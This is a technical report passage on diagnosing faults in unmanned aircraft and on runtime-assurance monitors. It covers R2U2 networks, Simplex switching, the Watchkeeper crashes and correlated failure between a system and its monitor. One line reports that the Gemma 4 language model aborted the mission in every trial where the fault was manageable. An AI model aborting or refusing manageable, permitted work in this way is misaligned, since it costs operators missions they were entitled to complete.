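Kulkarni and Schumann also suggest tolerating larger errors from a sensor in poor health, so that one fault does not set off a chain of others. But if, for example, the network misdiagnoses a healthy lidar as failing and the monitor relaxes its limits, the monitor might miss an error caused by a real obstacle or a new fault.

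Forecasts can also serve as evidence. *Diagnostic Reasoning using Prognostic Information for Unmanned Aerial Systems* adds predictions of battery discharge to R2U2, so that the diagnosis can account for an expected problem before it happens. The tests used a simulation of DragonEye, a small electric NASA aircraft.

### A battery, a controller and a motor

Kulkarni and Schumann demonstrate the design on a simulated electric powertrain. A battery supplies a motor through an electronic speed controller, and sensors measure temperature, voltage and current at all three. The network covers overheating, low charge and ageing in the battery, a bad bearing or winding in the motor, and two kinds of fault in the controller.

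In the simplest case, which needs no timed rules, every reading is normal except the motor current, and the network assigns a high probability to a bad bearing. In a second case, the battery voltage reading drops out for up to 30 seconds at a time. A rule that accepts a low voltage only after it has lasted 30 seconds removes these dropouts before they reach the network.

In the third case, a faulty bearing first makes the motor draw more current and later makes it overheat. After the motor overheats, the network gives both a bad bearing and a bad winding a high probability, so it can't tell which is the cause. The proposed solution is to check which fault became likely first. If the bearing's probability was above 0.7 for a set time before both probabilities were above 0.7, the bearing is the cause. The same rule applies to the winding.

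These rules identify the right fault in the published traces. But the bearing rule, as printed, does not require the probability of a winding fault to be low during the first stage. If both probabilities stay high for long enough, both rules are satisfied and the diagnosis is ambiguous again. The bearing rule also depends on the network assigning a higher probability to one fault early on. If the monitor restarted after the motor overheated, it would have no earlier diagnosis to use.

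The paper reports no error rates or running times. It plots a few simulated scenarios, and the rules were written with those scenarios in mind. It shows convincingly that a timed rule can remove a dropout, but gives little idea of how often the whole system would diagnose a real powertrain correctly.

### Software faults and attacks

R2U2's earlier trials covered a wider range of problems. Besides the altimeter outage and the overflowing magnetometer buffers, Schumann and colleagues tested a simulated software fault in which an almost full file system takes longer to store data. The delay holds up a message queue that the flight controls share, and the aircraft starts to pitch up and down.

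None of the software reported an error, so checks on single components would have found nothing. The network combined the file system's state, the queue's length and the oscillation, and its output indicated a software fault and healthy sensors and actuators. The oscillation began after about 30 seconds, but the diagnosis came only after about 100. The diagnosis was also coarse, because the separate health estimates for the file system and the queue barely changed.

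Rozier and Schumann later used R2U2 to diagnose attacks on DragonEye. Most tests used the aircraft's real flight computer in a laboratory, connected to a simulated flight. In one, an attacker set a control gain far too high, which made the aircraft oscillate. Turbulence can also cause oscillation, and an operator may have good reason to change a gain, so neither event proves an attack. The rule therefore required an oscillation that began within four minutes of the command and lasted a minute. Severe oscillation could destroy the aircraft before that minute has passed.

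Diagnosing a simulated hijacking also required the network. The attacker first sent many malformed packets while trying to connect, then requested information about the aircraft, and finally flooded it with commands to fly elsewhere. A later version of the experiment recorded how the probabilities changed.

| Latest evidence | Radio link healthy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 99% | 3% |
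| Many bad packets | 74% | 8% |
| Unusual commands, repeated often | 87% | 63% |
| Dangerous commands | 96% | 98% |
| Bad packets now too old to count | 99% | 40% |
| A flood of navigation commands | 99% | 95% |

At first, a faulty radio link was a reasonable explanation for the bad packets. As evidence for an attack grew, the attack explained the bad packets instead, so the probability that the link was healthy rose again. Separate alarms for the link and the attack could not have adjusted to each other this way.

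In the fifth row, the probability of an attack fell to 40% for about 24 seconds while the attack was still going on. This happened because the rule for bad packets looked back only 100 seconds, and the bad packets had dropped out of that window. A longer window would have prevented the fall, but old, unrelated faults would also have counted for longer.

The third attack shifted the aircraft's GPS position gradually. The network detected it from the growing difference between the GPS and inertial positions, but its prior probability of an attack was 50%, which is far too high for ordinary flying. Evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 99% would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1%. Poor GPS reception in mountains or between buildings can also cause such differences.

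Most of the numbers in these networks were educated guesses, which the team adjusted by trial and error. The published results show one demonstration flight for each attack and give no false-alarm rate. Writing the rules and models took 6 to 10 hours per attack, and setting up and running the simulations took another 15 to 45. Repeating this modest effort for every fault and attack an aircraft might meet would take a lot of work.

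### Learning to diagnose from examples

A learned method estimates the link between symptoms and causes from examples, so nobody has to fill in the tables. Researchers usually test these methods on many labelled cases and report error rates, which the R2U2 trials lack. But most of the cases are simulated. Kabaoglu and Sariel compared public datasets of drone faults, and in the largest, RflyMAD, only 497 of the 5,629 flights were real.

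*A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) cites a method for drone sensor faults that feeds Kalman filter residuals into a neural network. The method was up to 99.6% accurate in simulation but still needed testing in real flight.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) reports an average F1 of 96% across 20 classes in a simulation of engine faults on a crewed aircraft. The simulator generated its faults from an FMEA, so the method still relied on engineers to identify the possible faults. The choice of input mattered about five times as much as the choice of classifier. Better residuals may therefore improve a diagnosis more than a more elaborate neural network.

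The best evidence from real flights concerns propeller damage. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* reports 18 flights of a six-rotor drone whose blades were healthy or had 5% or 10% damage. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, its method detected 93% of the more serious damage and 81% of the less serious.

It also estimates which motor has the damaged blade and how severe the damage is, with an uncertainty range for the severity. These ranges were meant to contain the true severity 90% of the time and did so 92% to 100% of the time, so they were slightly wider than necessary. Nobody appears to have checked the probabilities from R2U2's networks this directly. But the results cover only one type of fault at two levels of damage, while an R2U2 network can cover a radio link, a file system and a GPS receiver together, though with much weaker evidence for its probabilities.

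Large language models might need neither hand-made tables nor training on fault data, because they already contain a lot of general engineering knowledge. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on seven PX4 flight logs, each with one artificial sensor failure. Seven logs are too few to establish reliability, since even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of about 40%.

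*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) has more data, but from a simulated underwater vehicle. The fault was a shift in the vehicle's centre of gravity, and each language model had to rank the possible causes. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the prompt.

| Model | True cause ranked first | True cause in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43–75% | 85–90% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 20–30% | 60–78% |
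| Gemma 4 12B | 8–13% | 30–42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0–5% | 10–28% |

The three smaller models ran locally and did much worse than GPT-5.5. An aircraft with no reliable data link would also have to run its model locally. Newer models would probably score higher. These rates are all for the same fault, so a program that always answered "centre of gravity" would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include other faults with similar symptoms and runs with no fault.

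The models also had to decide whether the vehicle should continue its mission or abort. Gemma 4 aborted in every trial where the fault was manageable.

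## Acting on a diagnosis

An aircraft can respond to a diagnosis by ignoring a sensor, flying differently, looking for more evidence or aborting the mission, as Gemma 4 did after every manageable fault. The best response depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right and how much damage a mistake would do.

| Response | Example | Effect of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a sensor | Mark the airspeed from a blocked pitot tube as invalid | The aircraft loses a good sensor |
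| Switch estimator or controller | Use control laws that do not need airspeed | Flight is less precise |
| Gather more evidence | Heat the tube and see whether the airspeed changes | The aircraft loses time and battery charge |
| Revise the world model | Raise the wind estimate | A real sensor fault stays hidden |
| Limit the flight | Avoid steep turns and stay away from people | The mission takes longer |
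| Land or open a parachute | Come down at the nearest safe site | The mission ends, and the landing may cause damage |
| Ask a person | Send the operator the evidence and the likely causes | The answer may come too late |

Suppose that acting on a wrong diagnosis costs W, and failing to act on a right one costs D. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, acting has the lower expected cost when

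p > W / (W + D)

For example, suppose a drone may have just landed. If stopping its motors in the air would destroy the £10,000 aircraft, and running them on the ground for a few more seconds would cost £1, the drone should stop them only when it is more than 99.99% likely to have landed. The costs are reversed for a suspect sensor with a good spare. Ignoring a working sensor might cost £1 and trusting a faulty one £10,000, so the drone should ignore the sensor if it is more than 0.01% likely to be faulty.

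### The Simplex pattern

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, the standard pattern for switching to a safer controller. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can. Runtime assurance is the general name for designs in which a trusted monitor can replace an untrusted function during operation. For an aircraft near a geofence, one cycle could work like this:

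1. Trusted sensors and software supply the aircraft's position, speed and direction.
2. The main controller, which might be a neural network, proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft by the next cycle. It then checks whether the backup could still turn the aircraft away from the boundary from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the proposed command. If not, the switch uses the backup's command instead.
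5. The backup keeps control until the aircraft meets the conditions for switching back.

The third step matters most because a monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was still inside the geofence would switch too late. An aircraft one metre from the boundary and flying towards it is still inside but can no longer turn in time.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives three requirements for a proof of safety. There must be a set of states from which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system within the set. The system must start in one of those states, and the monitor must never approve an unsafe action. Every cycle then ends with either an approved action or the backup's safe one, so the main controller can't cause an unsafe state, whatever it does.

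The proof fails if the inputs are wrong, as the ScanEagle's airspeed was. There is therefore disagreement over whether a monitor may share sensors with the function it checks. The backup must also be ready to take over, and Watchkeeper WK043's second side was not ready.

### When monitors disagree

An aircraft with several monitors needs a rule for resolving conflicting commands. Suppose a geofence monitor commands a left turn, but a helicopter is approaching from the left. A fixed order of priority could put avoiding mid-air collisions first, then avoiding the ground, then respecting the geofence. Such a rule is easy to verify, but it doesn't account for how likely each danger is.

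Another option is to rank the dangers by risk, which is probability multiplied by severity. If the turn carries a 1% chance of a collision with a severity of 10,000, its risk is 100. If the aircraft is certain to cross the geofence without the turn, but crossing over an empty field has a severity of only 10, the risk is 10 and the aircraft should cross. Over a crowd, the severity might be 1,000, and the aircraft should turn. A third manoeuvre, such as turning and climbing, may be safer than either. The ranking needs reasonable estimates of probability, which are hard to get in the seconds available.

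Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar conflict on the road. A car leaves its lane to give a cyclist plenty of room, and a separate lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist because the monitor has no information about why the car moved. For unmanned aircraft, the ASTM F3269 standard endorses conventional software as a monitor for autonomous functions. Jha and colleagues support independent monitors with their own sensing for last-second protection and for checking operating limits. For overall safety, they prefer a monitor that checks the whole plan several steps ahead, using the planner's model of the surroundings or a similar one.

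### The time budget

A monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the response to work. Suppose an aircraft flies straight towards a geofence at 20 metres per second, and its backup is a level turn with the wings banked at 30°. The radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g tan φ) = 20² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 71 metres

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. The aircraft moves another 71 metres towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. If detection, diagnosis and switching take 2 seconds in total, it covers 40 metres before the turn even starts. The trigger must therefore come about 111 metres before the boundary.

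| Case | Distance before the turn | Distance during the turn | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 2-second delay, 30° bank | 40 m | 71 m | 111 m |
| Delay of 4 seconds | 80 m | 71 m | 151 m |
| Bank of 45° | 40 m | 41 m | 81 m |
| Speed of 40 m/s | 80 m | 283 m | 363 m |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s | 50 m | 101 m | 151 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. A tailwind adds distance because it carries the aircraft forward throughout the manoeuvre and because the aircraft must turn through more than a right angle to stop drifting towards the boundary. These figures exclude the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn, and one extra second would add 20 metres in the first case.

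Many of the diagnostic methods described so far would use up this budget. The landing-site monitor that ran its network ten times took about 35 seconds, or 700 metres of flight at this speed. R2U2 diagnosed a software fault about 70 seconds, or 1.4 kilometres, after the aircraft began to oscillate. An aircraft in immediate danger should therefore respond to the detection before looking for the cause, and that response has to be safe whatever the cause is. Circling at a fixed airspeed would have been a bad choice for the ScanEagle, because the autopilot would still have been following the false reading.

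An aircraft can run out of height as well as distance. The ScanEagle began its third stall with less height than it had lost in its second. Even an instant switch at that point might not have saved it, so the monitor had to act on the false airspeed rather than wait for another stall.

Switching early is safer but restricts the mission. On a square site 1 kilometre across, a margin of 111 metres on every side leaves 61% of the area for normal flight, and a margin of 151 metres leaves 49%. A monitor that accounts for the aircraft's direction can recover much of the lost area. An aircraft approaching the boundary at an angle of 30° needs a margin of only about 30 metres, even with the same 2-second delay.

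The aircraft may also switch back and forth between the main controller and the backup. If the main controller regains control as soon as the aircraft has turned away from the boundary, it may steer straight back towards it, because its goal has not changed. Returning control only at a greater distance, say 200 metres, slows the cycle but may not end it. A latch that keeps the backup in control until an operator clears it ends the cycle, but a single false alarm can then end the mission. A third option is to send the planner the limit it was about to break, so that it can make a new plan.

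### Sensors, model or world

Simplex changes which controller flies the aircraft but does not correct the underlying error. Jha and colleagues give the fullest account of how an inferred cause could be used to correct it, in a design they call model-centred assurance. Their examples come from self-driving cars, starting with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never predicted that path correctly.

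Most perception software works from the sensors up to a model of the world. Jha and colleagues reverse this:

1. The system keeps a model of its surroundings, including objects, their types and their likely movements.
2. It uses the model to predict what each sensor's software should report next.
3. Each sensor returns the difference between its report and the prediction.
4. A small difference leads to a small correction of the model. A large one counts as a surprise, and a slower process with more general knowledge looks for the cause.

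The first three steps resemble a Kalman filter, but the model also covers properties such as an object's type and intentions. It can also hold competing hypotheses. If an object might be a bicycle or a pedestrian, the two hypotheses predict different positions in the next image, and the system favours the hypothesis with the smaller prediction error.

After an unexpected observation, the system can adjust its sensors, revise its model or act on the world. It can use the pattern of errors to help choose among these. This report adds the aviation examples to the paper's own.

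| Pattern | Likely cause | Response | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor or a few similar ones, briefly | A glitch | Ignore them for a few readings | A single jump in GPS position |
| Lasting errors with an outside cause | Cameras dazzled by the sun | Change the world by moving into shade | Turn so that the sun is behind the camera |
| A whole class of sensor | Hardware fault or fog | Use another source | Replace camera positions with GPS |
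| Many different sensors | The world has changed unexpectedly | Correct the model or rebuild it | Raise the wind estimate after a sudden change |

General knowledge can also resolve a surprise. In one example, a car on a motorway follows a van with a bicycle painted on the back. As the car gets closer, its camera software changes the label from "van" to "bicycle". The slower process uses the rule that bicycles are not allowed on motorways to keep the label "van". This process can also prevent surprises by adding "ghosts", possible objects that no sensor can detect. If a lorry blocks the view, the system adds a ghost vehicle behind it and makes a plan that is safe whether or not a real vehicle is there.

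The main hazard is an error that never causes a surprise. If the perception software cannot detect red cars, the model predicts none and none are detected, so every prediction error is small until the car hits one. Something similar happened on the PX4 flight with an iced pitot tube, where the filter adapted to the false airspeed. Jha and colleagues propose looking for such errors before deployment by running the system in a simulator and comparing the model it builds with the simulated world. They suggest a few million simulated miles, but this can find only errors that the simulator can reproduce.

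They also argue that the slower process can only make the model more cautious, so its mistakes cannot make the system less safe. This is true of ghosts but not of the painted bicycle, because the rule would also remove from the model a real cyclist riding illegally on the motorway. Ignoring a sensor carries the same risk if only that sensor has detected an obstacle.

The paper is conceptual, with no mathematics or experiment, although Jha and colleagues were working on a case study. They say a critical next step is to find out whether surprises always occur when they should, perhaps by injecting faults in simulation. Kalman filters are good evidence for the basic loop of prediction and correction, but not for the slower reasoning about causes.

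### A safety layer that uses learned outputs

Runtime assurance normally keeps learned outputs out of the monitor, which can make the monitor very cautious. Bansal and colleagues started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a car's safety layer detects obstacles by lidar. Its algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A distant obstacle has to be taller than a near one, so the formula also determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a halt. But it has no information about lanes, so it may also halt for a parked car in the next one.

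Synergistic Simplex passes information both ways between the two layers. The safety layer can send the learned planner a list of obstacles and request a new plan before it brakes. It also receives the learned layer's estimate of the lane boundaries. It still brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

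The safety layer may use a learned output only if it is independent of the function the layer protects, here the learned obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread. Two functions are independent if no path of arrows connects them in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-cleaning step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a fault there could disable both the detector and its backup. They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, such as the planner, because using them in the safety layer would form a loop that their proof does not cover.

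If only the obstacle detector fails, the guarantee is the same as before. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, but the newer one is riskier. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe behaviour, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The table uses the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

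| Design | Probability of unsafe behaviour when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The definition of independence allows them to share a camera or another upstream source of error. In the experiments, both outputs came from a single end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++, and probably shared some of its early layers. Fog or an unfamiliar road could then corrupt both at once. A lane fault can now lead the safety layer to ignore an obstacle it would previously have braked for, although Bansal and colleagues write that such a fault introduces no new failure modes.

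The team tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, running each design ten times in each scenario with a learned layer that always missed the obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car without a safety layer crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in one run and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a different simulator, requesting a new route from the planner let the car get past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs.

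These results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. The obstacles all stood still, the sensors all worked, and the team assumed the lane estimates were correct, so the tests did not explore the added risk. A multirotor could use the same backup by stopping in a hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft would need a different backup and a new proof.

### Landed at 325 feet

Britain lost two Watchkeepers before the 2017 crashes because their software registered a landing while they were still in the air. The flight computer has no physical switch to detect touchdown. Such switches had sometimes failed on an earlier aircraft, and Thales expected rough landing strips to damage them. The computer instead infers a landing from other evidence, as the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains:

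- The aircraft must be in landing mode.
- The laser altimeters must read less than 1 metre. This opens a short period in which the software looks for a touchdown.
- The difference between a measure of vertical acceleration and the pitch rate must exceed a limit for a tenth of a second. This normally happens when the main wheels hit the ground and the nose drops.

The software then allows for a bounce before it records the aircraft as on the ground. Next, it moves the tail surfaces to press the nosewheel onto the runway for steering.

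This is abduction with only one hypothesis, a landing, which would explain the evidence. But on 2 November 2015, at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, WK006 was descending through fog and low cloud. The lasers reflected off the cloud just below it, and the nose dropped because the aircraft was steering onto its approach path. The table shows WK006's third and last approach.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
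|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 feet | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres |
| 61 | – | The nose drops, and the software registers a touchdown and a bounce |
| 59 | – | The time limit for completing the landing expires |
| 58 | 325 feet | The software records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 22 | 136 feet | The software rejects both altimeters because their readings are inconsistent |
| 2 | 23 feet | The software begins its after-landing actions and pushes the nose down |
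| 0 | 0 feet | The aircraft hits the runway 35° nose-down |

The software had almost a minute to correct its mistake, but it kept a conclusion based on altimeter readings even after rejecting those readings. A comparison with GPS or barometric height would have exposed the error at the start, and the inquiry criticised the lack of one. The altimeters' specifications could also have revealed the problem, because the software began using them at about 110 metres and they work only up to about 50 metres, or 80 at most over a bright surface.

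One monitor caught the error on both earlier approaches, and the computer aborted them. The computer aborts an approach if the aircraft does not complete its landing within 2.8 seconds of the altimeters reading less than 1 metre. An abort also resets the record to "in the air". The crew's displays gave little sign of the cause. They showed a "land status timeout" message each time and, briefly on the second approach, "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce after touchdown.

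Before the first approach, the crew switched off the ground-proximity abort, as their reference cards instructed for low cloud. After the second abort, they discussed the problem with the authorising officer and selected Master Override, which disables every automatic abort. The override also removed the step that would have reset the false landing. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, but the voice recording contains no discussion of waiting for a break in the weather.

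The inquiry named the cloud, the use of the laser readings at that height and the flawed software logic as causes. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), Thales had since 2013 limited its own flights from West Wales Airport because of such cloud, but had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down.

WK031 had crashed at West Wales Airport a year earlier, on 16 October 2014. FlightGlobal reports that its crew did not trust the laser altimeters over a wet runway and selected Master Override to prevent an abort. In turbulence, the software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet above the runway and pushed the nose down. The ground station indicated that the aircraft had landed, and the crew learned of the crash from a radio call.

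In this case, the response to one suspected fault made another error more likely. When the computer rejects both altimeters under Master Override, it starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1, to allow for errors in GPS height. This gives it much more time in which to mistake turbulence for a landing. The Defence Safety Authority confirms that WK031's false touchdown occurred after the checks had started at 20 metres. If the override had prevented the abort but still required a believable height before the after-landing actions, the crew could have landed without this risk.

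The two Amazon MK30 crashes in Oregon involved a similar error. According to DroneDJ (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The NTSB's record for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. Flying writes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area, a disputed point.

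Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the motors stopped at heights of 217 and 183 feet. A multirotor falls as soon as it loses power, so stopping the motors needs much stronger evidence than ignoring a sensor does. Any independent height reading of more than a few metres would have been a good reason to keep the motors running.

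## How much safety independence adds

An independent check adds less safety the more often it fails in the same situations as the system it checks. If the main system and the monitor each fail in one situation in 1,000, both will fail together in one in a million only if their failures are statistically independent, which they usually are not.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Some situations are harder than others, and the failure of one channel is a sign that the situation is hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the correct formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

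P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two channels' average failure probabilities. The difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂ give each channel's probability of failure in a given situation. Their covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 90% of situations are easy and defeat each channel one time in 10,000, while 10% are hard and defeat each one time in 100. Each channel's average failure probability is

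0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

and the simple product is about 1.2 in a million. The true probability of a joint failure is

0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.00001

The probability that both channels fail is 10 in a million, about eight times the product of their individual failure probabilities. If the first channel has failed, the situation is 92% likely to be a hard one, so the second channel's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 0.9%.

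The result changes if different situations are hard for each channel.

| Overlap between the two hard 10%s | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| Complete | 10 in a million |
| Only what chance would produce | 1.2 in a million |
| None | 0.2 in a million |

When two channels have no failure conditions in common, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent channels would. This is a good reason to pair a camera with a GPS receiver. Fog obscures the camera's view but doesn't affect the receiver, and tall buildings block satellite signals but give the camera many features to track.

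Engineers rarely know the covariance. To measure it directly, they have to wait for joint failures, and at a rate of 10 in a million they would need an average of 100,000 situations to see one.

### Programs written separately

The classic evidence against independence comes from ordinary software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and checked the results against those of a well-tested reference program.

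The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half the faults occurred in more than one version of the program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results at limited precision. Others checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. Every shared fault they had analysed affected versions from both universities. They cautioned that the result came from one small program and did not show that separate versions are useless.

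Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the first 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

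Redundancy still helped. Single versions failed an average of 387 tests, and groups of three versions that took a majority vote failed an average of 131. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

### Errors that learned models share

Object detectors make mistakes far more often than those programs did, so their shared errors are easier to measure. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. The table shows three of their 21 pairs. Its last column assumes both detectors in a pair have the same error rate, which gives the largest possible product.

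| Pair of detectors | Only one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family | 8.7% | 14.5% | At most 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, different designs | 17.9% | 9.6% | At most 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD, the pair with the fewest shared errors | 25.1% | 7.1% | At most 3.9% |

Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors, but even the best pair shared nearly twice as many as independent detectors would. When Nagao and Machida combined five designs, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects. With the same detector on five cameras up to 1.2 metres apart, all five results were wrong on 9.7%.

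Sometimes changing the model cannot remove a shared error. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to identify land cover in an image of farmland taken at 204 wavelengths. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five training runs. If ten classifiers were each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, they would be expected to all misclassify the same pixel less than once. Most of the shared errors confused classes that looked too similar at those wavelengths, so a monitor would need a different sensor to catch them. The four most accurate classifiers also shared more of their errors than average, which suggests that better models are not necessarily more independent.

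Other kinds of model show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), different models' errors on a set of housing data were all positively correlated. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models that accept both images and text on 522 visual tasks. Where five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. A second language model that reviews the first one's plan may therefore miss the same errors. None of these measurements comes from a drone in flight, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

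### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating something else about the monitor. Instead of the probability that it fails in a given situation, they use the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect monitor, in their sense, never fails at its safety task, however long it runs. This is a believable claim only for something very simple, such as software that compares height with a limit, which engineers can analyse completely. If q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, then

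P(both fail) ≤ p₁ × q

The argument has three steps:

1. Both can fail together only if the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect monitor fails every time the main system does.
3. The monitor is either perfect or imperfect in every situation alike. For known values of p₁ and q, a failure of the main system in one situation therefore does not change the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and the two probabilities multiply.

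Suppose the main system fails in one situation in 1,000, and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The probability of a joint failure is then at most one in 100,000. That limit does not hold for a monitor that fails in 1% of situations, because those might include every situation in which the main system fails, and the probability of a joint failure could then be as high as one in 1,000.

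The bound depends on several assumptions. The monitor's response must make the system safe, and its rule must describe the real danger. Engineers must account separately for hardware failures. They must also find no fault in the finished monitor, since a single one would make q equal to 1. Finally, the two channels must have no common cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby allow for doubt about this with an extra term, C:

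P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p₁ × q

Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the result in the example to two in 100,000. If p₁ and q were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Once the product is well below C, removing common causes helps more than improving either channel. They consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability.

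### Monitors that act when they should not

An aircraft's main system works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby use hourly rates for this case. They also include unnecessary interventions:

Missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F × q₁

Unnecessary interventions per hour ≤ M₂ + G × q₂

F is the rate of dangerous failures in the main system, and G is the rate at which an imperfect monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The monitor is imperfect at detecting failures with probability q₁ and at avoiding unnecessary interventions with probability q₂. M₁ and M₂ cover shared parts, such as a common sensor.

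Suppose a £10,000 drone fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor can open a parachute. Let q₁ and q₂ be 1%, G be one in 100 hours, and M₁ and M₂ be one in a million hours. The formulas then give at most 11 missed failures and 101 unnecessary parachute landings per million hours. If a parachute landing causes £2,000 of damage, the missed failures cost at most 11p an hour and the unnecessary landings at most about 20p, compared with £10 an hour for crashes without a monitor.

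Littlewood and Rushby leave the cost of correct interventions out of their formulas because they assume that another system takes over. On this drone, the parachute would also open for good reason about 1,000 times per million hours, at a cost of about £2 an hour. The monitor is still well worth having, but a more reliable main system would now save more money than a better monitor.

A monitor can also follow its rule perfectly and still do harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines flight 903, a crewed Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a data bus fault. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor reset the bus, which blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery. A claim that a monitor is perfect can only cover whether it follows its rule, because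 how well the rule indicates danger varies between situations.

### Nearly perfect monitors and linked doubts

Testing cannot distinguish a perfect monitor from one that fails once in ten billion uses. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore accept a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is below a tiny limit ε. If a fleet will need its monitors 10,000 times, an ε of one in a million gives about a 99% chance that none of them fails. With q now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

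P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + p₁ × q

If ε is one in 10 million, p₁ is one in 100,000 and q is 1%, the result is about two in 10 million.

The advantage of this version is that successful tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, although it may take a great many. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, the upper limit on q fell only from 78% to 74% after 100,000 failure-free tests, but to 0.014% after 10 million.

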